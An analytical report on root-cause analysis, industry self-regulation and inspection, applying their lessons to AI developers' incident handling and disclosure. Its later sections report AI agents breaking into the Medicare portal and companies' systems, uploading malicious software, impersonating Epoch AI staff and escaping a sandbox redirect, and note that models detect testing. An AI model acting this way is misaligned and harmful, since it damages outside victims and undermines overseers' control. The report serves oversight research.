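The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* (2015) attributes many of the failures to what hospitals do after they find the causes. The foundation, a US nonprofit, added "and action" to the method's name to emphasize this step. It recommends ranking corrective actions by how little they depend on people's memory. The ranking uses a scale that the VA's patient safety center developed in 2001 from one that other industries had long used to protect workers.

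The table gives some of the foundation's examples. The last column applies the same ranking to AI developers, which the foundation did not consider.

| Strength | In a hospital | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Connectors that cannot physically attach to the wrong tube; the same model of medication pump on every ward; fewer steps in a procedure | A test environment with no route to the internet |
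| Intermediate | A checklist before surgery; software that warns of dangerous drug combinations; extra staff at busy times | A monitor that alerts staff when an agent gets internet access |
| Weaker | Training; warning labels; a new written policy; one person checking another's calculation | A reminder to write clearer instructions for each test |

Training ranks low because staff leave, and even those who stay forget what they learned or make mistakes when they are tired. Retraining the nurse who made an error also doesn't prevent another nurse in the same situation from making it. The foundation accepts that weak actions are often necessary, since people have to learn how to use new equipment, but wants every analysis to produce at least one intermediate or stronger action.

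This ranking is based on engineering experience, and nobody has tested it thoroughly in hospitals. Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues noted in *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (2017) that no trial had examined how well the method or its solutions work.

Kellogg and colleagues read all 302 root-cause analyses that a 750-bed teaching hospital in New York State performed after serious events between 2001 and 2008. In 196 of them, the hospital's investigators proposed no changes, generally because they judged that care had met the accepted standard. That is a poor reason to propose none, because a badly designed procedure can harm a patient even when everyone follows it correctly.

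The other 106 analyses produced an average of 4.7 proposed solutions each. Training was the most common, at 20 percent, followed by process changes at 19.6 percent and reinforcing an existing policy at 15.2 percent. (The total number of solutions is 731 in the paper's summary and 499 in its results. The average fits the smaller number.) Training and policy reminders are both weak because they rely on people's memory, so at least a third of the solutions were weak. Process changes are harder to classify, because removing a step is a strong action and writing a new protocol is a weak one.

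In one case, a surgical team left a sponge inside a patient. The investigators decided that the hospital's policy for counting sponges was "effective as written", attributed the event to human error and proposed reminding staff of the policy at meetings. Surgical teams continued to leave objects inside patients throughout the eight years, although the hospital analyzed every case.

Kellogg and colleagues plausibly blame the weak solutions for these repeats, but their study cannot prove it. The hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, so some repeats were likely even if the rate had fallen. The researchers also did not compare the hospital with a similar one that had stronger solutions.

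### Why investigators settle for weak fixes

Weak fixes are quick and cheap. A team with a 45-day deadline can schedule a training session, but replacing every medication pump takes money and months of work. The *Action hierarchy tool* from the Betsy Lehman Center, a Massachusetts patient safety agency, notes that solutions that change the system are often harder to engineer.

*Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020) examined two years of serious events at 43 public hospitals and institutes in Hong Kong. Most recommendations were weak, as in American hospitals, and investigators had attributed a high proportion of root causes to staff behavior. Kwok and colleagues blame a lack of training, tools and expertise, the choice of people for the investigating panels, and the difficulty of making large changes.

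Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017), in *The problem with root cause analysis*, add that local investigators work for the organization they are investigating. They have to preserve relationships with colleagues and superiors, and may stop looking when they reach a cause that suits everyone. Their report may omit causes the hospital cannot fix, such as a supplier's badly designed equipment. The deadline for the report makes this worse because finishing it can become the goal.

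Peerally and colleagues also object to the name "root cause analysis" because it implies that an event has one cause. They think that timelines and the "five whys" encourage investigators to describe a simple chain of events when several conditions may have combined. PSNet describes a patient who underwent a heart procedure meant for someone with a similar name. In a traditional inquiry, investigators might have blamed the nurse who sent the patient without a consent form, but the root cause analysis revealed 17 errors, including the scheduling system's use of names instead of record numbers to identify patients.

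Many investigations are incomplete. *Experience feedback committees*, a study of French hospital departments, found that only 21 of 91 analyses covered all seven categories of underlying causes that the hospitals' chosen method required.

Peerally and colleagues cite estimates that hospitals implement between 45 and 70 percent of the actions their investigators recommend. At those rates, the average analysis in the New York hospital would have led to two or three changes, some of them training sessions.

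Peerally and colleagues illustrate the result with a real case of cataract surgery, in which a surgeon replaces the clouded lens of a patient's eye. A surgeon implanted the wrong lens because there were two in the operating room and the double check failed. The hospital responded with a protocol that made the surgeon responsible for selecting the lens, along with training, better documentation and a poster about double checks. A year later, another surgeon there chose and implanted the wrong lens. None of the reported changes would have physically kept a second lens out of the room.

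### The veterans' hospitals

The best case for root-cause analysis comes from the VA, which runs more than 150 hospitals. Since 1999 it has collected their analyses in a central database, and it requires an analysis of every suicide on a ward.

Suicide prevention is an unlikely success for root-cause analysis. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a review of research on community mental health services, reports criticism that the method suits rare, complex events such as suicide poorly because investigators rarely find a root cause. The VA avoided much of this difficulty by pooling reports from many hospitals and looking for physical hazards that patients had used to harm themselves on the wards. The same kinds of hazard kept appearing, and staff could identify them without having to explain why each patient was suicidal.

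A group that included engineers, architects, nurses, doctors and lawyers turned these findings into a checklist for inspecting mental health wards, with suggestions for removing each hazard. Mills and Watts report in *A Checklist to Identify Inpatient Suicide Hazards in Veterans Affairs Hospitals* that 113 facilities found 7,642 hazards in the first year and dealt with 5,834 of them (76 percent). The VA made the checklist compulsory in late 2007 and had hospitals report quarterly what they had found and fixed.

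*Sustained Effectiveness of the Mental Health Environment of Care Checklist* (Watts, Shiner and colleagues, 2016) reports 24 suicides on these mental health wards from 2000 until the checklist was introduced, and five from then until 2015. The rate fell from 4.2 to 0.74 per 100,000 admissions, a drop of 82 percent. No suicides occurred in the last three years of the study.

In an interview with VA Research Currents (2016), Watts attributed the lasting effect to changes in the building, which staff don't have to remember. A checklist alone ranks only as an intermediate action, but this one was more effective because it led hospitals to take strong actions.

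### How much credit the checklist deserves

The 82 percent drop probably overstates the effect, because the rate was already falling. In the same study, it fell from 6.1 per 100,000 admissions in 2002 to 2.4 in 2007, before most hospitals had used the checklist for long. The table shows how many suicides would be expected in 2008–2015 under three assumptions, based on the study's yearly rates and its average of about 78,000 admissions a year.

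| Assumption about the rate without the checklist | Expected suicides, 2008–2015 |
|---|---|
| It stays at its 2001–2007 average | About 26 |
| It keeps falling by the same percentage each year, about 12 percent | About 10 |
| It keeps falling by the same amount each year until it reaches zero | About 5 |

The actual number was five, so the checklist prevented about 21 deaths on the first assumption, about five on the second and none on the third. The third is hard to believe, since it means suicides would have disappeared by 2013 without any new measure. The second is more realistic, but with so few deaths, chance could explain part of the difference between ten and five. Root-cause analysis may also have caused some of the earlier decline, because hospitals had been investigating individual suicides since 1999 and could act on what they found.

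An earlier study from the same group, summarized in the VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Mental Health Environment of Care Checklist (MHEOCC)*, found that the suicide rate per day of care had fallen by 62 percent. Patient Safety Solutions' *VA Checklist Reduces Suicide Risk* (2012) reports an estimated fall of 21 percent in non-VA hospitals over the same period, which strengthens the case for the checklist. The earlier study put the rate before the checklist at 2.64 per 100,000 admissions, well below the later study's 4.2, and the later paper does not explain the difference. The rate fell by at least two-thirds whichever figure is used.

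Watts and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Hospitals may not have reported every suicide, the patients they admitted may have changed, and some patients may have died after discharge instead. The VA introduced the checklist in all its hospitals at once, leaving none without it for comparison. The researchers also worked for the VA center that runs the patient safety program, so the study was partly a self-evaluation.

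Physical changes can also be undone. Watts warned that new staff who did not know why a fixture was missing might put it back after a complaint. Patient Safety Solutions reported that, after one inpatient suicide, an inspector general found many problems in how staff assessed the ward's safety and how managers oversaw it.

### What an AI developer shares with the VA

The VA's investigators had several advantages over those in the wrong-lens case. They could compare many similar events, specialists designed the fixes, and a national office made every hospital adopt them. The VA also had staff whose job was to see the work through, including a full-time patient safety manager at each facility. Such staff mattered at a hospital described in *Preventing healthcare-associated MRSA bacteremia*. The hospital tried to copy a British rule that doctors and nurses analyze every case of a dangerous bloodstream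 infection, but the staff who treated the patients did not take up the task. The analyses happened only after the infection control team took over.

| Condition | On the VA's wards | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| A fix that does not rely on memory | Hospitals removed physical hazards | Available for test environments, much less so for a model's behavior |
| Many similar cases | A database covering all VA hospitals | Millions of transcripts of its own, but few details of competitors' incidents |
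| A reliable count of the harm | Deaths on a ward are hard to miss, and the VA knew how many patients it admitted | Mostly missing, since incidents have gone unnoticed for months |
| Follow-up | Reports every three months on hazards found and removed | Possible, but outsiders rarely see the results |
| Stable surroundings | A ward changes little from year to year | Missing, since developers release new models every few months |

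Developers have their best opportunity with the first condition, because disconnecting a test from the internet is much easier than rebuilding a ward. But developers also propose weak fixes. After releasing a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, OpenAI made promises such as asking managers to give more weight to testers' unease. Developers have the engineers to make stronger fixes, but those engineers face release dates, just as hospital investigators face a 45-day deadline.

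The lack of a reliable count of incidents is the most serious obstacle. The VA could tell within a few years that deaths had fallen. An AI developer that does not know how many incidents it misses may keep a useless fix for years, or drop a good one because better monitoring has raised the number of recorded incidents.

AI developers could adopt some of hospital reformers' advice without waiting for better data. The National Patient Safety Foundation recommends giving one named person, not a committee, the authority and resources to carry out each action by a set date. Someone should also measure whether the action worked. Top management should approve or reject every recommendation and record its reasons for any rejection. At OpenAI, such a record would have shown who refused the extra monitoring that two employees requested before the Hugging Face break-in, and why. *Root cause analysis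 in the NHS*, a critique of practice in Britain's health service, proposes that people who do not manage a service should investigate its incidents.

### Hospitals were not policing themselves

None of these hospitals chose freely whether to investigate. State rules required the New York hospital to analyze serious events and upload its reports to a state database. The Joint Commission required analyses as a condition of accreditation, and its *Guidelines for development of strong corrective actions* says that every action needs a measure. The VA, a government department, could order its hospitals to use the checklist, and an inspector general could examine whether they used it properly.

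Requiring hospitals to investigate did not guarantee good results either. The New York hospital followed the rules and still chose many weak fixes. *Investigating the investigations*, a study of senior healthcare leaders in Australia, notes that wrong-site surgery and suicides in hospital continue there despite strict oversight. An overseer that checks only whether a report exists will not learn whether the fix works. Studies of inspection in other industries are a better guide to what outside checks can add.

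The hospital studies suggest that root-cause analysis can reduce harm when it leads to strong fixes that someone follows up. A developer that investigates its own incidents without an accreditor, a state database or a government owner would be relying on an arrangement these studies did not test.

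## Does industry self-policing work without inspectors?

Hospitals investigated their failures partly because accreditors and governments required it. The American chemical industry came closer to policing itself. In 1989 its trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care, a safety and environmental program mandatory for its members. Members graded their own progress, and for more than a decade the program did not require outside verification. Many chemical companies never joined the association, so researchers can compare members with non-members.

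### Chemical companies that graded themselves

The association created the program after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with a favorable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so even a careful company had reason to want careless ones to improve.

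Responsible Care asked members to adopt more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, but it decided how much and what kind, so in principle it could comply by using less office paper. Each company's chief executive signed a yearly self-assessment. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the rules, but it had never done so.

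King and Lenox (2000) tested whether this was enough. They used the toxic emissions reports that US law requires factories to file, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and adjusted for each plant's size and industry. Members polluted more than comparable companies to begin with. After the program started, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than two.

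These figures don't prove that joining made companies worse. When a second analysis of how companies compared with their peers controlled for each company's unchanging characteristics, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Environmental groups may also have shifted their attention to companies outside the program, which would have pushed non-members to improve faster. But King and Lenox found no sign that membership helped.

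Companies that choose to join a program may differ from others in ways that also affect their pollution. To account for this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, looked for influences on a company's decision to join that should not directly affect a particular plant. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Political pressure over a New Jersey plant might make Dow more likely to join, but it would not directly change emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant's emissions change after Dow joins for that reason, the program is the likely cause.

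Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used this method to study pollution from 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar nonmembers. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4 percent a year, so membership would have offset nearly four years of reductions. The size of the effect is uncertain. In the earlier draft, which used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee, the researchers found no average change in most versions of the analysis and a rise of 7 to 9 percent in a few. Neither the draft nor the final paper supports the claim that the program reduced pollution.

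### Fewer accidents, by some estimates

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a more favorable result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), though the result depends heavily on how they made the comparison. They examined 2,963 chemical plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in the hospital.

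| Method | How it compares the two groups | Accidents per 100 plants a year |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rates | Counts accidents at members' and non-members' plants | 0.47 more at members' plants |
| Matching | Compares members' plants with non-members' plants that have similar recorded characteristics | 0.66 fewer at members' plants |
| Instrumental variables | Uses pollution rules that made some companies likelier to join but should not affect accidents | 2.99 fewer at members' plants, a drop of 69 percent |

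People usually quote the last estimate, but it relies on a demanding assumption. The researchers' slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show that without the program, members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year, almost four times the rate at non-members' plants. Members may have run unusually dangerous plants, but the gap is large. The result also met only a loose standard of statistical significance, and the researchers found no significant effect on fatal accidents. The matching estimate implies a drop of about 30 percent, which would still be valuable.

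Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference between accidents and pollution to who bears the cost. An explosion costs the company money through liability and insurance, and workers want to avoid one for their own safety. Managers can often prevent explosions with closer attention. Cutting pollution may require new equipment, and most of the benefit goes to people outside the company.

The distinction applies fairly well to AI agents. If an agent deletes its developer's research data, the developer will probably fix the cause without being told to. Outside enforcement is more useful when an agent breaks into another company's servers.

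Responsible Care may have helped the chemical industry's reputation even where it did not reduce pollution. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that one company's accident did less harm to other companies in the industry after the program began. This benefited members but weakened one of their reasons for making careless members improve.

### What outside certification added

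From 2005, the association required members to hire accredited outside auditors, who visited company headquarters and some of the plants. Every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*).

Two studies found no clear benefit from certification. The final version of Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest improvement.

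One likely reason is that the auditors certified that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and tracking its progress, so a company with unambitious goals could pass. The White House accord gives its external auditors a similarly limited task. Another possible reason is that the program no longer required much beyond the law. By 2002, government rules covered 75 percent of its original activities, up from 13 percent in 1988.

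### Nuclear operators and the regulator behind them

Nuclear power is the usual example of self-policing that worked. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The best-known study of INPO is Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. The title refers to the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

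About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team of INPO staff and engineers on loan from other utilities. They spend around two weeks watching operators work and looking for weaknesses, and INPO then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It does not publish the ratings but reveals them at a yearly meeting of the industry's chief executives, so an executive whose plant is rated poorly faces colleagues who know about it. A poor rating can also cost money, because the utilities' joint insurer considers it when setting premiums.

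INPO cannot close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can. Rees called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had twice given its assessment of a plant to the commission, and one of those cases led to a shutdown.

Pressure from colleagues was not always enough. INPO criticized the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then took its complaints to the utility's board, and the top executives left.

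Plants became much more reliable. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned emergency shutdowns in 1980 and about one a year by the mid-1990s. Nobody can say how much of this improvement INPO caused, because every utility with a reactor joined, so there is no comparison group, and the commission tightened its own rules over the same period.

Peers and regulators can also miss the same problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. INPO had not caught the damage during its visits, and the commission had let the plant delay an inspection by several weeks.

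King and Lenox think INPO succeeded where Responsible Care did not because it had fewer members, because regulation limited competition between them, and because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could punish members that shirked. With a single success and no comparison group, nobody can tell which of these mattered most.

### What a random inspection changes

The effect of inspections is hard to measure because inspectors usually visit workplaces where something has just gone wrong, and injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year even without an inspection.

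*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) studied companies in dangerous industries that California's workplace safety agency had chosen at random for inspection from 1996 to 2006. The researchers compared 409 of these companies with 409 similar ones that the agency had not chosen. The inspected companies later had 9.4 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower injury costs. The improvement lasted at least five years, and the researchers found no sign of lost jobs or sales.

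The study used insurance claims to count injuries rather than the companies' own injury logs. In testimony to Congress about the study, Levine (2012) explained that inspectors often order a company to keep fuller logs, so recorded injuries can rise even as the workplace becomes safer. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled after the government fined a few of them for poor record-keeping. AI developers' incident counts could jump similarly when inspections begin.

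The Department of Labor rated the California evidence as moderate. The researchers did not have the list the agency had drawn its names from, so they had to pick the comparison companies themselves.

A federal program randomly selected workplaces for safety inspections. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimated that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a drop of 9 percent. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a review by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the research, reports a smaller effect based on the analysis the researchers had planned in advance. Across the 13,251 workplaces in that analysis, those inspected had 4 percent fewer serious injuries over about four years, or 0.8 fewer per inspection, and the result narrowly missed the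 usual standard of statistical significance. That estimate is probably too low, because inspectors also visited about a quarter of the comparison workplaces within three years.

An inspection cost the government about $3,400, or roughly $1,400 per serious injury avoided on the higher estimate of injuries prevented and $4,300 on the lower one. Johnson and colleagues calculate that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces where inspections would prevent the most.

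All of these workplaces, inspected or not, were subject to safety laws and could expect a visit. The studies therefore measure the effect of one more inspection, but not the effect of knowing that an inspector might come. An industry without inspectors would lose both effects.

California also requires employers to run their own safety programs, which must include investigating the causes of injuries. This is close to a legal duty to perform root-cause analysis. *What's so scary about I2P2?*, an article in the trade magazine ISHN, reports on a study of this rule by the research organization RAND. RAND found that the rule's overall effect on safety was real but not very large. Inspectors often just read the company's written program. When they looked further and cited a company for failing to train workers, fix hazards or investigate injuries, its injury rate fell by more than 20 percent over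 the next two years. Only about 5 percent of inspections led to such citations.

Inspectors did not cite companies at random, so part of that drop may have been a return to normal after a bad period. Still, the finding fits the experience of the chemical industry's auditors, who also checked procedures more than outcomes.

### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency may waive much or all of the usual fine for a company that looks for its own violations, reports them promptly and fixes them. In a 2010 paper, the legal scholar Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, one of the researchers behind the inspection studies, asked when companies that promise to police themselves in this way follow through. They studied industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003.

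Companies that promised to police themselves were more likely to do so when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were less likely to follow through if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law. Self-policing therefore worked worst at the companies that most needed to improve. Short and Toffel concluded that it can support ordinary enforcement but not replace it. Their evidence is weaker than a randomized experiment's, because regulators choose whom to watch and may choose companies that would have changed anyway.

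The finding about threats should also concern supporters of regulation, because a company that signs a commitment under government threat may do little to honor it. Steady inspection seems to work better, but the White House accord does not provide for inspection by a public agency.

The safety record of companies in a voluntary program can also mislead. The federal workplace safety agency runs one for employers with good safety systems, and members' injury rates are far below their industry averages. But Levine points out that a company must have a below-average rate to join and to stay in. Suppose 100 average companies adopt the program's methods and the methods have no effect. Some will have fewer injuries over the next two years by luck, and only those can become members, so the program will appear to have cut injuries. A program that admitted only AI developers with few reported incidents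 would have the same flaw.

### Boeing employees acting for the government

Governments sometimes let companies do part of the inspector's job. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, lets aircraft manufacturers' employees approve parts of a new design on its behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees had this authority, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. Two 737 MAXs crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

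In both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a flight control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had made the program more powerful during development. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA did not know enough about MCAS to judge it independently.

A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that, in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated unexpectedly, and considered the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee found that four Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about the test and that none of them told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents in this role said they perceived potential undue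 pressure.

The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for certification work for decades while flying became extremely safe, so the 737 MAX crashes do not prove that delegation always fails. The agency also could not easily have hired enough engineers to do all the work itself. But it had too few experts to notice when a routine item had become dangerous, and the Boeing employees acting for it had to report problems to their own employer. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individuals who act for it and prohibited managers from interfering with their work.

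The internal checking teams in the White House accord are in a similar position to those Boeing employees, but they have no federal agency to report to and no comparable law against interference.

### How closely AI resembles these industries

The small number of leading AI developers helps the case for an AI version of INPO. Six companies signed the accord, and a body that size could know each member's record in detail. The companies also partly share a reputation, since the break-in by OpenAI's models brought scrutiny to all of them. But chemical companies shared a reputation too, and it did not make members cut pollution faster than non-members.

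Competition makes the nuclear model harder for AI labs to copy. When utilities set up INPO, most were local monopolies that could recover safety costs through state-approved prices. They could lend engineers to inspect each other's plants while revealing little of value to a competitor. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's training systems would see valuable secrets, and Anthropic could reasonably refuse the inspection. An AI version of INPO would need inspectors who don't work for any developer, and would have to pay them enough to keep them from leaving for one.

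INPO could also judge plants by figures that everyone accepted, such as unplanned shutdowns and workers' radiation exposure. AI developers have no equivalent, since incident counts depend heavily on monitoring, and safety test scores are less useful when models can detect that they are being tested. King and Lenox could evaluate Responsible Care only because the law required factories to report their emissions, and they note that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. Without mandatory reporting in a common format, outsiders could not tell whether the accord works.

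AI also changes too quickly for checks this infrequent. INPO visits a plant about every two years, and a Responsible Care certificate lasts three. A developer may release several generations of models in that time. Auditors could certify a developer's procedures, which change more slowly, but studies of the chemical industry found no clear benefit from this. Short, frequent visits to check specific facts would suit AI better. An inspector could pick a test environment without notice, try to reach the internet from inside it, and time how long staff take to stop the test.

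Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, based on Andrew King's research, lists what successful programs tend to have: pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation, clear and impartial evaluation of members, and a forum where members can change the rules. The accord provides the forum through regular meetings of the companies. In Europe, the AI Office could provide the threat of regulation, though its authority over tests before release is in doubt. The United States has no comparable regulator for AI.

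A regulator could test directly whether inspections reduce faults at AI developers by choosing test environments at random within each company, inspecting those, and later having a separate team look for faults in both the inspected and uninspected ones. Inspecting three companies and leaving three alone would reveal little, because there are only six large ones. Engineers would probably apply some lessons from the inspections to every environment, so the trial would understate the benefit. The companies could run such a trial voluntarily under the accord if they let an outside evaluator choose the environments and publish the results.

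## Do developers disclose failures and keep commitments under competition?

An industry without inspectors depends on its members to report their own failures and to keep safety promises that slow them down or cost them money. AI developers' record in 2026 is mixed. Some published their failures within days, while Google waited until a newspaper asked. Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause, but nine months later it delayed a training run when no rule required it to.

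### How Australia learned of the Medicare break-in

In June 2026, OpenAI used an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on June 19, Australian time, it broke into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November.

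OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10. The company took up to 54 days to notice the break-in and at least 29 more to tell the victim.

OpenAI sent its warning to the agency's address for security tips from the public and called the matter a "security vulnerability". But the email did explain that a model had used the flaw to read internal files, and that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records. Staff found the email in a routine check almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the government's main cybersecurity officials learned of it nine days after OpenAI sent it. The government was responsible for much of the nine-day delay, so a legal deadline for developers would work better if agencies also had someone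 on duty to receive the reports.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long (Fortune, *'Expressed my disappointment'*, 2026). OpenAI apologized on September 28 in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It also set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk (Stanciuc, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, 2026). A week later, Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, appeared before Australian lawmakers. OpenAI conceded that day that it had botched its handling of the incident (The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, 2026).

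OpenAI said it had waited so that it could finish its own investigation. If so, the case is better evidence of poor procedures than of commercial secrecy. Anthropic made the opposite choice in July. It says it relied on a quick search by an AI agent partly because it wanted to disclose incidents fast. The search missed a fourth incident, but the organizations Anthropic had already contacted could check their systems without waiting for it to be found.

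Existing reporting laws would probably not have made OpenAI disclose the incident sooner. Data breach laws usually apply when personal information is exposed, and Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported AI break-ins exposed none. They also find that no such incident has clearly qualified for reporting under US state AI laws. Those laws would in any case require OpenAI to notify state officials, not a victim in Australia.

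### Google's break-ins and a fault that four developers shared

In May 2026, Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems during a hacking exercise run by Irregular, the contractor whose test environment also led to Anthropic's hacking incidents. The model was supposed to retrieve information from a fictional company, but a real company had the same name, and the test environment was accidentally connected to the internet. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the model guessed passwords in one case and used exposed login details in the other two. The model stopped when it recognized that the companies were real.

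Irregular says it told the relevant developers in late July. Google confirmed the incidents on September 18, and Fischer and Presta report that it did so only after The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said her team had contacted the affected companies. Google therefore took nearly two months to tell the public, but the affected companies may have heard much sooner.

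The delay still made it easy for the public to misread the incidents, because the announcements came one at a time over seven weeks. After Google confirmed its incidents, Irregular said that the breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta during its tests were all part of one issue. The break-in at Hugging Face was separate. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, points out that four developers independently losing control of their models would be news about what the models can do, while one misconfigured test environment is news about managing a supplier.

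The supplier's mistake is only part of the explanation. Gemini stopped when it identified companies as real, while the Anthropic model that uploaded malicious software usually kept going even when staff made it clearer that the internet was real. Outsiders can compare the two models only because both companies eventually described what happened.

### What came before each disclosure

The table compares how long developers took to go public once they knew about an incident.

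| Incident | What came before the public account | Time from the developer's discovery |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Hugging Face had announced the attack | One day |
| Anthropic's first three hacking incidents | OpenAI's disclosure had led Anthropic to search its records | Six days |
| OpenAI's agent at Medicare | OpenAI had notified the Australian government | About six weeks |
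| Gemini at three companies | A newspaper had asked Google for comment | Nearly two months |

OpenAI disclosed fastest when the victim had already gone public. Anthropic disclosed almost as quickly, even though at least two of its victims had noticed nothing. However, it acted in the days after the Hugging Face disclosure, when every developer could expect questions. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and the table cannot include incidents that developers have kept secret.

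Developers also differ in how much they publish about lesser incidents. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 26 cases in which agents misbehaved outside tests designed to provoke them. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models, three came from an OpenAI blog post, and two were shared anonymously by companies. Because the list relies mostly on public reports, companies that publish more look worse in it, and Anthropic's share of the cases doesn't measure its models' share of all misbehavior. The compilers also could not rule out much worse incidents that companies had missed or kept to themselves.

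### Two reports that no law required

In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, a company that evaluates AI models, gave some agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, for answers that didn't exist. They probed the site for weaknesses and impersonated Epoch's staff. Neely (2026) recounts in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that Trajectory redirected the agents to a copy of the site, but they twice found their way back to the real one. Epoch AI reports in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* that the agents accessed no private data.

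The two organizations published their accounts on the same day in November. Trajectory's disclosed an embarrassing gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed that evaluators get a website's consent before a test, monitor the agents during it and report fully afterward.

Neely thinks each organization behaved well because it was certain the other would publish. Neely also thinks safety rules usually begin this way. Insurers paid for ship inspections in the nineteenth century, and fire insurers funded the testing of electrical products from 1894, decades before governments made similar requirements law. But those insurers paid for the losses, so they had a reason to demand good records, and they could refuse to cover a bad ship, whereas an AI developer can run a test without an insurer's approval.

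The pressure Neely describes also works only if the victim knows what happened. Epoch knew, but Services Australia did not until OpenAI told it. Neely concedes that two reports are little evidence and that both organizations could improve their reputations by being open. Neither was protecting the launch of a leading model, so the episode is weak evidence of what a company does when being candid might lose it customers.

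### What listed companies tell investors

Stock market rules might force developers to disclose more. Anthropic filed for a public share offering in October, as Hoefer notes, and listed companies must tell investors about significant risks.

Annual reports from companies that are already listed suggest that investors will learn little about individual incidents. Jaworski (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used language models to classify 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in the UK. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8 percent in 2020 to 41.2 percent in 2025, but only 4.3 percent of the 2025 reports said anything substantive about that risk. Seven of the 9,821 reports disclosed a harm from AI. The pattern is similar among American companies. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) analyzed more than 30,000 filings and found that mentions of AI risk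 rose from 4 percent in 2020 to over 43 percent in 2024, and that many were generic.

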